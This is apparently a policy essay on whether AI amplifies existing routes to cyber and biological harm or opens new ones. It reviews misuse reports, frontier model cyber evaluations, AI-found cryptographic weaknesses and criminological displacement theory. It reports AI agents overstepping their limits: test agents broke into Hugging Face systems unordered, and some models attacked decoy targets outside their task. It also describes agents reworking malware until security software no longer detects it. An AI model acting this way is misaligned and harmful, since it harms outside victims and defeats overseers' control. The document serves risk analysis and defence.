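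This second study had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift as the first did. But it suggests a different reading of the first study: the bottleneck in 2025 may have been the novice's ability to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it. When an agent acts on its own, the novice's lack of skill matters much less. A novice's mistakes at a laboratory bench are not as easy to avoid, unless the laboratory is automated.

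The practice systems were also easier to attack than many real targets, because they had flaws for participants to find and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and note that defenders may gain from AI too.

### What Anthropic found attackers doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used models below its most capable class. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to measure, for example as the hours between breaking in and taking the data. Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle at once. Depth seems to mean how far into a victim's systems an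 attacker can get, including systems he doesn't understand.

Anthropic links one espionage operation to the Russian state and considers it consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They were particularly interested in military drones and stole the complete software development kit for one drone's vision system. Their methods were all familiar, including deceptive messages, stolen passwords and malicious software. AI helped at every stage, from compiling lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but people chose the targets.

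The biggest change was in speed. Spies usually use a hacking tool until security software can detect it, then have to spend time and money building another. In this operation, AI agents tested the group's tools against security products and altered any that were detected, repeating the process until the products no longer detected them.

The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. It shows all three kinds of uplift:

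- One intruder needed about three hours to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems.
- One operator searched 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and keys that their developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- The intruders often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal and let it work out where the valuable data was.

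Criminals stole and sold data in all these ways before AI, but Anthropic says AI now lets one person get more done. It estimates that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

Another operator in the report, a French-speaking political activist, seems to have worked alone. He targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. He also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a website where people could look up individuals linked to a political movement. For a month he paid nothing for AI because he used stolen accounts.

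People still made the most important decisions in these operations, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the data. More AI autonomy didn't always mean more damage, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

### New flaws and familiar techniques

Anthropic concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but some attackers found flaws that nobody had documented before. The activist used one to take over at least four websites. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws, and confirmed several previously unknown ones in a major security product. In one month, its agents also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.

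These findings don't contradict Anthropic's conclusion if "technique" means the general method, because each new flaw was used in a known way. Cornish had the same difficulty telling a new crime script from a variant of an old one.

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse, so the average criminal probably gains less from AI than these cases suggest. The same selection makes the absence of new techniques more convincing, because Anthropic would probably have included any it had found. But Anthropic can only report what it detected on its own service, and an attacker with a new method might also be better at hiding.

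The larger problem is that measuring uplift as Anthropic defines it requires knowing how much harm the attackers would have done without AI, and nobody observed that. The activist may have been a beginner whom AI made dangerous, or an experienced programmer who would have broken into, say, five organisations without AI instead of 14. Anthropic presents his campaign as evidence that AI has closed the gap between minor activists and the most capable hacking groups, but whether it is depends on how skilled he was to begin with.

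### The British assessment

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed the wide availability of software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap open models and illicit resale of access to other models. Security professionals originally used such software to test their own defences. One of these programs was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

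The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Compared with human attackers, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They were noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be quieter. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

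This supports Anthropic's conclusion with evidence from an agency that does not sell AI models. But the NCSC reported a rise in attacks that used AI, and the total number of attacks may not have risen. If a gang that used to break in by hand starts using an AI agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total stays the same. Three weeks earlier, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

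The NCSC takes a similar longer-term view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review. It expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, but considers it unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. In early December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. This need not conflict with its November finding, which was about attacks that had already happened, because attackers may take months to use what the newest models can do.

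### What cybercriminals say about AI

Unlike trials or victims, criminals' own conversations can show whether they find AI useful. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) examined 163 discussions among 1,661 people on 21 cybercrime forums from January to July 2025. The forums ranged from beginner sites to ones that admitted only vetted members.

The criminals were increasingly curious about AI. Some tried to misuse legal products, and others tried to build their own models for crime. But they also doubted that AI worked well enough, and worried about what it would do to their business and whether using it would expose them. Dupont and colleagues treat AI as an innovation that spreads through a community in stages, where a few enthusiasts try it first and the majority wait for evidence that it works. In their view, the criminals were still at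 an early stage in 2025.

They also warn against exaggeration by companies that sell security products and by the researchers and journalists who write about AI. A report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks, but security professionals quickly disputed the claim.

The study can't show how common AI use was among criminals, because the researchers searched specifically for discussions of AI and kept only those of the 12,707 resulting threads that met their criteria. People on forums may also boast about tools they hardly use, or keep quiet about ones that make them money. Forum users' doubts about AI are still useful evidence, since someone who already wants to commit crimes has little reason to understate what it can do for him.

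By the time Anthropic published its cases a little over a year later, AI agents had improved much and attackers could download ready-made software for running them. Criminals' hesitation in early 2025 is therefore consistent with the rise that the NCSC saw in late 2026. The hesitation suggests that new tools reach most criminals with a delay, so a lack of attacks soon after a model's release is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

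### How far trials and cases support each other

In a trial, random assignment makes the groups similar, so a clear difference between them is probably due to AI. But the participants are volunteers who risk nothing and have little reason to persist after a bad week. Real attackers, such as ShinyHunters affiliates, have motives, money and victims, but nobody has randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, so its effect on their attacks is harder to isolate.

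Both kinds of evidence suggest that AI speeds up parts of known routes. The trials found modest gains but were often too small to confirm them. The cases describe much larger gains, but the attackers used newer tools than most trial participants did, and Anthropic selected the cases because they were striking. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the newer tools and how much from the selection.

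The evidence is weaker on whether AI turns novices into capable attackers. In biology, AI helped novices with written tasks but did not clearly help them complete a long sequence of laboratory work. In hacking, AI agents in 2026 could solve the practice challenges for someone with almost no skill. Several real campaigns fit that pattern, but Anthropic's report doesn't establish that complete beginners ran them. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to actual attacks. The database would be most useful if it also recorded what the attackers could do before they had AI.

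### Whether a large enough gain in scale is a new route

Criminals who steal data from 200 companies in the time they used to need for two are still using the same method. The ShinyHunters cases and the Russian case are therefore amplification. The activist's case is harder to classify because one person did work that Anthropic thinks would have required a team. If he could never have done it alone without AI, the route was new to him, even though it used only known steps.

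A gain in speed can still make a defence useless, even when the steps of an attack stay the same. Suppose a hacking tool works for three days before security software learns to block it, and the attacker needs two weeks to build another. He has a working tool 18% of the time. If he halves the rebuilding time to one week, he has one 30% of the time, which is worse for defenders but not disastrous. If AI agents cut it to an hour, he has one 99% of the time, and blocking known tools hardly slows him down. Anthropic describes this danger as partly theoretical, and defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour instead of known tools. The NCSC's remark that current agents are noisy suggests that looking for suspicious behaviour still works.

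Damage can also grow faster than the number of attacks. Suppose a country has enough specialists to deal promptly with 100 serious break-ins a month. A break-in handled promptly costs $1 million, and one that has to wait costs $5 million. With 100 break-ins a month, the total is $100 million. With 1,000, it is $4.6 billion, because 900 victims have to wait. Ten times as many attacks cause 46 times as much damage, without any attacker doing anything new.

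This is better described as an old route, because the old countermeasures still work on each individual attack. An organisation that repairs its known weaknesses is protected whether ten criminals or ten thousand are looking for them. But total harm can grow faster than the number of successful attacks, because a large enough rise in that number can also raise the damage per success, which is another term in the formula for expected harm. It may be hard to predict from past incidents when that will happen.

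## New routes: the candidate cases and what they show

Anthropic and the NCSC found familiar techniques in nearly all the attacks they examined. The best candidates for new routes come mostly from tests and laboratories. They are an OpenAI model that can find and exploit software flaws without help, weaknesses that AI models found in the mathematics of encryption, a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone, and viruses whose genomes an AI model designed. Each was a first, but what is new can be the method, who can use it, its cost, or only what it produces.

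### GPT-6 Astra and the evidence for its rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

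Some of the evidence came from standard sets of hacking tasks. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including those from FrontierCyber, a test run by the security company Irregular. Astra's scores on recent browser flaws and on ExploitGym come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs | Not given | 100% |
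| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same for 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | Lower | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various software | Lower | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Reach 226 attack goals on real products, with no planted flaws | 34 | 86 |

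The perfect score on old flaws is the least informative number in the table because OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. The 39% score on recent flaws better indicates what Astra can do with unfamiliar software. While working on the recent flaws, it also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

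OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could delegate work to up to 64 other agents. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control, though a real attacker would first have to get onto the machine.

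These tests are the strongest evidence for the rating, because no person supplied the ideas and the flaws were unknown. But the first Critical condition requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are not many. The condition also covers flaws of every severity. OpenAI based its judgment on all the evidence together and did not say how many systems would be enough.

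Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the rating less support. Astra found serious zero-days in a common database system, a browser and a mobile phone, and it solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser attack worked only because the sandbox, which normally confines the code a web page runs, was switched off for the test.

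OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and they attacked different products with different set-ups. Both findings can be true if Astra, given a day or two and many helpers, can break some of the best-protected software, but not reliably. Whether that counts as "many" systems is a judgment call. A cautious company would probably make the same one, since waiting for proof would have meant developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

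### The British test network

Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra could attack a whole company network instead of a single program. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for the model to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's paper on the test, reports that the designers had also put the network through a security review.

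GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50. The institute concludes that AI models' cyber capabilities have advanced rapidly since April.

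The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, an error in the set-up gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters a lot, because the NCSC had found real AI agents noisy and easy to detect. In Irregular's tests, Astra evaded detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. If an intruder had to escape notice at three separate points, with even odds at each, it would get through undetected only one time in eight. Detection may be the new bottleneck for attackers on well-watched networks, but many companies have nobody watching at night.

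The test also bears on the second Critical condition, which concerns novel attack strategies that a model devises from only a general goal. Nobody had planted a route, so the models had to find one themselves. The institute's result is strong evidence of autonomy but weaker evidence of novelty, because a model can find a route that the designers did not know about by using known techniques.

### What OpenAI did and what its rules prescribe

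OpenAI only partly carried out the halt that its framework requires for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until safeguards were in place. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI wrote that by 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met those controls, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting.

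OpenAI has two reasonable replies. First, the rule requires a halt only until safeguards have been specified, so the company could argue that work could continue under its new controls. Second, the rule applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI acted before it was sure of that. For most of August, it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating.

OpenAI was also still applying the April 2025 framework, which it had meant to update before any model became Critical. On 1 September, it cleared Astra for release under its standard for High models, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers therefore can't tell how much more protection the Critical rating required.

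The timing shows a weakness in the rules. OpenAI could discover that Astra might be Critical only by testing it, and by then people inside the company were already using it. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only after the warning. A rule that requires safeguards during development can work only if the company tests often enough to notice a model approaching the threshold, or installs the safeguards before they are needed.

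### A new attack or the end of a scarcity

Astra's attacks in these tests were of familiar kinds. Government hackers, commercial exploit developers and competitors in hacking contests have all broken into hardened browsers by chaining previously unknown flaws. Astra did the same work without an expert directing it, in days rather than the months it can take a person. The Critical rating rests mainly on the condition about zero-days, so it reflects Astra's ability to automate this work. OpenAI has not shown that Astra opens a new route, if "new" means using a method that nobody has used before.

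The best reply is that defenders had been relying on a shortage of skilled attackers. Suppose 200 people in the world can build a complete attack on a modern browser, and each needs three months. Together they could produce 800 attacks a year. Astra needed 41 hours for its attack on the official browser. A system that kept up this pace around the clock would produce about 210 a year, so four of them would match all the experts in the world. (One success in a test is a poor basis for a yearly rate, and there may not be 800 exploitable flaws to find, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the point.)

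A lower price also changes who is worth attacking. An attack of this kind that costs $1 million makes sense against a minister's phone but not a dentist's, while at $1,000 it may make sense against both. The dentist has never needed to plan for an attacker with a zero-day, so the threat is new to her even though the minister's security staff have known about it for years.

Defenders can use the same abilities. After the tests, Astra wrote patches for the flaws and reports describing them, and OpenAI passed both to the software's maintainers. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it on machines that have installed the update. Easier discovery could eventually leave fewer flaws to exploit, but old computers that don't get updates, such as one in a dentist's office, will remain vulnerable for some time.

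Astra therefore meets the actor, cost and scale senses of "new", provided that attackers can access its capabilities. Ending a scarcity can matter more than inventing a technique. But this is a much larger version of a change that OpenAI's High tier covers, in which a model removes the bottlenecks to operating at scale.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A stronger candidate for a new method appeared on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

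These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so every program that uses a weak algorithm is affected, including those whose programmers made no mistakes. A zero-day, by contrast, affects a particular program, whose maker can correct it. Fixing a weak algorithm means replacing it everywhere, which takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years to newer "post-quantum" algorithms, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Cornish suggested grouping crimes by what would prevent them, and by that standard an attack on the mathematics belongs in a different group from an attack on a program.

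This case also differs in what people could do before. Experts already knew how to find browser flaws, whereas no one had published these weaknesses. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But someone may have known about the weaknesses without publishing them. Researchers at IBM understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, in the 1970s and kept it secret until after academics had rediscovered it about 15 years later. A state agency could likewise have known about the present weaknesses, in which case AI has opened the route only for others.

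A weakness is also not necessarily a usable attack. Suppose breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ operations and an attacker's computers can do a billion billion per second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. A mathematical discovery that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ operations would cut that to about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would consider this a major result, but it would not make anyone's messages less safe. If the discovery reduced the work to 2⁶⁰ operations, the attack would take about a second. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed where their findings fall between these extremes.

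The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US networks, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments could both be right, because some information must stay secret much longer than the rest. A foreign service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a practical attack, which matters for government secrets that must be kept for decades but not for someone's grocery payment.

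The findings may be hard to contain. Someone who knows the weakness may be able to exploit it without AI, so restricting the models protects people only while the knowledge stays secret. Two companies separately made such discoveries within a few months, which suggests that other developers with equally capable models could too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

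On the public evidence, AI has found new knowledge that somebody might use to build a new route. Neither of OpenAI's Critical conditions for cybersecurity mentions cryptography, so it's unclear how the framework would classify a model with this ability. The condition on novel strategies comes closest, but it requires complete attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

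In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks on practice targets. No person had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved.

People have been breaking into companies for decades, so the harm was not new. Harm without malice was not new either. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers although he apparently meant it only to spread unnoticed. But the worm followed the steps he had written, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked something outside the task they had been set.

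That makes the actor new in a stronger sense than an amateur who gains an expert's abilities. In routine activity theory, a crime requires a motivated offender, and rational choice theory explains the crime by what he hopes to gain. Here the person who started the process wanted test results. Refusing suspicious requests or checking who holds an account would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI itself and the request was legitimate. The incident was also not misuse in the usual sense, because misuse is deliberate.

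The number of such attacks depends on different quantities from those that govern ordinary crime:

unordered attacks = agent runs × share of runs that attack something off limits × chance of success.

The number of break-ins can be estimated without assuming that anyone intends harm. If a company carries out a million agent runs, one in 100,000 of them goes after an outside system, and half of those get in, there will be five break-ins. Wider use of agents increases the number of runs, and better hacking skills increase the share of attempts that succeed. Only the share of runs that go after an outside system depends on how the models behave.

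OpenAI later tried to measure that behaviour by adding decoy targets to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but 56% is not a rate for ordinary work, because the tasks were unusually difficult and the model had been told to develop attacks. OpenAI has also warned that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can notice when they are being evaluated.

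The remedies were mostly conventional. OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then strengthened the barriers around each job and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. ExploitGym now runs offline. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Staff aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a warning sign, but the barriers are still necessary because an agent can do a lot in that time.

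Hugging Face and other possible victims can defend themselves much as before, since a well-secured system keeps out intruders whatever their motives. The change is greater for AI developers, who must treat their own tests as possible sources of attacks that have no criminal or foreign spy behind them. This is a new route if routes are defined partly by the kind of actor, but it may be an old one if they are defined only by method.

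### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on genetic sequences had generated complete genomes for new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The researchers built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 became working viruses. Some of these outperformed the natural virus used as the template.

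Scientists had been able to build that virus from its known sequence since 2003. The new step was writing a different sequence for a whole genome that worked. The genome is only about 5,400 genetic letters long, and skilled people chose the template, built the designs and tested them. About 19 in 20 designs failed.

The result is a new capability but not a new route to harm. Nobody was trying to make a weapon, and designing a virus that kills bacteria in a dish involves almost nothing that an attacker would have to do. The result does support Sandbrink's expectation that specialised design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, because it shows that such tools can do more than copy nature. We can't tell from 16 bacteriophages how far this ability extends to larger and more dangerous viruses.

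The five cases of biological misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report also can't show whether its most capable models would open a route to novel weapons, because according to Anthropic none of the cases involved those models.

### Tests for novel biological weapons

OpenAI tests for a Critical level in biology with four prediction tasks based on unpublished or withheld laboratory results. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to design a new threat. The table shows Astra's score or that of versions without trained refusals, whichever is better.

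| What the model predicts | Best score | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy package their DNA | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well three previously unstudied bat viruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

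Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the gene-therapy task it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable evidence that its large advance in hacking did not come with a similar one in biological design. But the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set the last three partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that thresholds are hard to set. All four tasks also test prediction, so they can't show whether a model could run a laboratory by itself and make a known agent, which would also qualify as Critical.

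Such tests can accidentally reveal information about their answers. OpenAI retired an older one that asked models to pick out proteins that bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had exactly one right answer.

Anthropic relies more on human experts. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists described in its threshold for novel weapons. It based this conclusion largely on exercises in which the model failed to provide the strategic judgment, ideas and reliable technical advice that such a specialist would.

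Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, but they criticised how few people the finding relied on. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three in ten qualified specialists would have found the model good enough to replace a colleague, a random panel of three would still include none of them about a third of the time. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not asked outsiders to check this assessment, although it had given them access to the model for several other risks.

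The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. The task was to design genetic sequences. People had two or three hours, and the model had about $50 of computing, which the reviewers thought was between a tenth and a half of the cost of the people's time. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so Anthropic could check their suspicion fairly easily by raising the limit.

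The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two harmless research problems, one about bacteriophages and the other about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

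The participants said the task was impossible in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it was three weeks' work. Three weeks is 120 hours at eight hours a day, five days a week, so the model made the work about seven and a half times as fast. This would open a new route for a team that had only two days, but people planning a biological attack usually have longer, and for a team with three weeks it would be amplification.

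No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were or cited research that was only loosely relevant. Speed was not the main limit in any of these cases. Specialists are valuable partly because they know which ideas are not worth trying. If the model can't supply that judgment, a team that lacks it may just reach a bad plan sooner.

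Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether the improvement is enough. He doubts that this procedure will give warning before a model, or a better way of using one, overcomes the remaining failures. OpenAI's numerical thresholds are easier to check, though one based on a survey of 14 experts is still largely a judgment.

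## Displacement and diffusion of benefits: what crime research has measured

When someone closes a route to harm, the people who were using it may give up or find a way around. A preventive measure is less useful if most of them find a way around it, and more useful if it also deters people it wasn't aimed at. Since the 1970s, criminologists have studied how offenders get around such measures, but until the 1990s they noticed the wider benefits only by chance. Most of their evidence concerns common crimes such as burglary and drug dealing, though a few studies deal with terrorists, card fraudsters and hackers.

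### Six kinds of displacement

Thomas Reppetto distinguished five kinds of displacement in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990 (Andresen, 2010, *Displacement*). The table gives two examples of each kind. The computer crime examples are based on the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Electronic crime displacement*.

| What changes | Ordinary crime | Computer crime |
|---|---|---|
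| Place | Burglars leave a patrolled neighbourhood for the next one | Hackers turn to countries with weaker network security or lighter penalties |
| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol has gone home | Fraudsters act when traffic is heavy, so that their transactions are harder to spot |
| Target | Burglars pass a house with an alarm and break in next door | Hackers turn from large companies to small ones with poorer security |
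| Method | Thieves find another way to steal cars that have steering locks | Intruders bribe or threaten staff to get access |
| Offence | Car thieves turn to armed robbery | Fraudsters who can't break into accounts force people to withdraw cash |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over after the police arrest the old one | New hackers attack a company after the police arrest the old ones |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* excludes the last kind because the new dealer is a replacement and has not adapted to anything. The difference should matter to the police, since further arrests will achieve little while the corner remains a good place to sell drugs.

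A single change can also fit more than one kind of displacement. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Some helped shipments bypass security checks, and others supplied information or access cards. CREST counts this as a change of offender, but the traffickers' method also changed.

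A change of method matters most for the question of routes, because the offender keeps his goal but replaces some of the steps. If a burglar can no longer force the back door and learns to talk his way in at the front, he is using a different route to the same harm. A burglar who only moves to the next street usually repeats the steps he already knows.

### When displacement is an improvement

Barr and Pease argued that displacement can be a success if it reduces harm. Suppose a measure stops 100 robberies that would each have done $10,000 of harm, and the robbers commit 100 shoplifting offences instead, each doing $200 of harm. Displacement is complete because the number of crimes is the same, but the harm has fallen from $1 million to $20,000. Barr and Pease called such shifts benign, and they called shifts that increase harm malign, as when car thieves take up armed robbery.

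Displacement can also be benign if it spreads the same crimes more fairly, as when burglars who kept returning to a few households start choosing victims more widely. It can also be benign if a drug market moves from a residential street to a place where it affects fewer people.

For the most serious attacks, whether displacement leads to more or less harmful ones matters more than how many occur. A measure that pushes a terrorist group from a weapon that could kill thousands to one that could kill dozens may prevent most of the deaths without preventing any attacks. A measure could also push a group toward a deadlier weapon, and a count of attacks would not show the difference.

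### Diffusion of benefits and its two causes

Clarke and Weisburd proposed two explanations for diffusion of benefits.

One explanation for diffusion of benefits is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A bus operator in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The operator had taken one of the camera buses around local schools, and the cameras had helped catch some young vandals. The children apparently concluded that any bus might have a camera. In parts of New Jersey, nuisance telephone calls fell by about 20% after caller identification became available, although only 1% or 2% of customers had it.

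The other explanation is discouragement, in which offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort, even if they are no more likely to be caught. On one British housing estate, burglars often stole cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. When the meters were replaced in homes that had already been burgled, burglary fell in the other homes too. Burglars could no longer count on finding cash in a meter, so breaking into a house at random was less likely to be worth the effort.

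Deterrence and discouragement probably differ in how long they last. Deterrence here depends on offenders overestimating the risk, and a boy who scratches his name on a few buses without consequence may correct that mistake. Discouragement can last longer if the rewards really have fallen. Skilled hackers may be especially hard to deter by bluff, because they can often test many systems remotely to find out which ones are protected.

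Diffusion can also make a successful measure look like a failure. When cameras were new on the London Underground, thefts and robberies fell both at the stations that had them and at nearby stations that did not. A researcher who used the nearby stations for comparison would see little difference and might conclude that the cameras had not worked.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a measure in 2003 that shows how large displacement or diffusion is compared with a measure's direct effect. It requires crime counts from three areas: the treated area, a neighbouring area where displaced crime would be likely to appear, and a control area that shows the general trend. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula, which can be written as

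quotient = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀),

where T, N and C are the counts in the treated, neighbouring and control areas, and 0 and 1 mean before and after.

Suppose offences in the treated area fall from 200 to 150 while the control area stays at 1,000. The denominator is then 0.15 − 0.20, or −0.05. If offences in the neighbouring area rise from 100 to 110, the numerator is 0.11 − 0.10, or 0.01, and the quotient is −0.2. Displacement to the neighbouring area has offset a fifth of the reduction, leaving 40 fewer offences overall. The table shows how the result changes with the figures for the neighbouring and control areas.

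| Neighbouring area | Control area | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 1,000 to 1,000 | −0.2 | A fifth of the gain has moved |
| 100 to 95 | 1,000 to 1,000 | +0.1 | Diffusion adds a tenth to the gain |
| 100 to 150 | 1,000 to 1,000 | −1 | The whole gain has moved |
| 100 to 100 | 1,000 to 900 | −0.33 | A third of the gain has moved |

In the last row, offences in the neighbouring area stayed at 100, while crime in the control area fell by a tenth. If the other two areas had followed the same trend, the neighbouring area would have had 90 offences and the treated area 180. The neighbouring area had 10 more than that and the treated area 30 fewer, which gives the ratio of one to three.

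The quotient is unreliable when the measure had little effect. If offences in the treated area had fallen only from 200 to 198, perhaps by chance, the same rise of 10 next door would give a quotient of −5, which looks like severe displacement. A poorly chosen neighbouring area can also distort the quotient. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a ring of uniform width, because it may include unrelated crimes in places across a river or a busy road where the offenders would not go.

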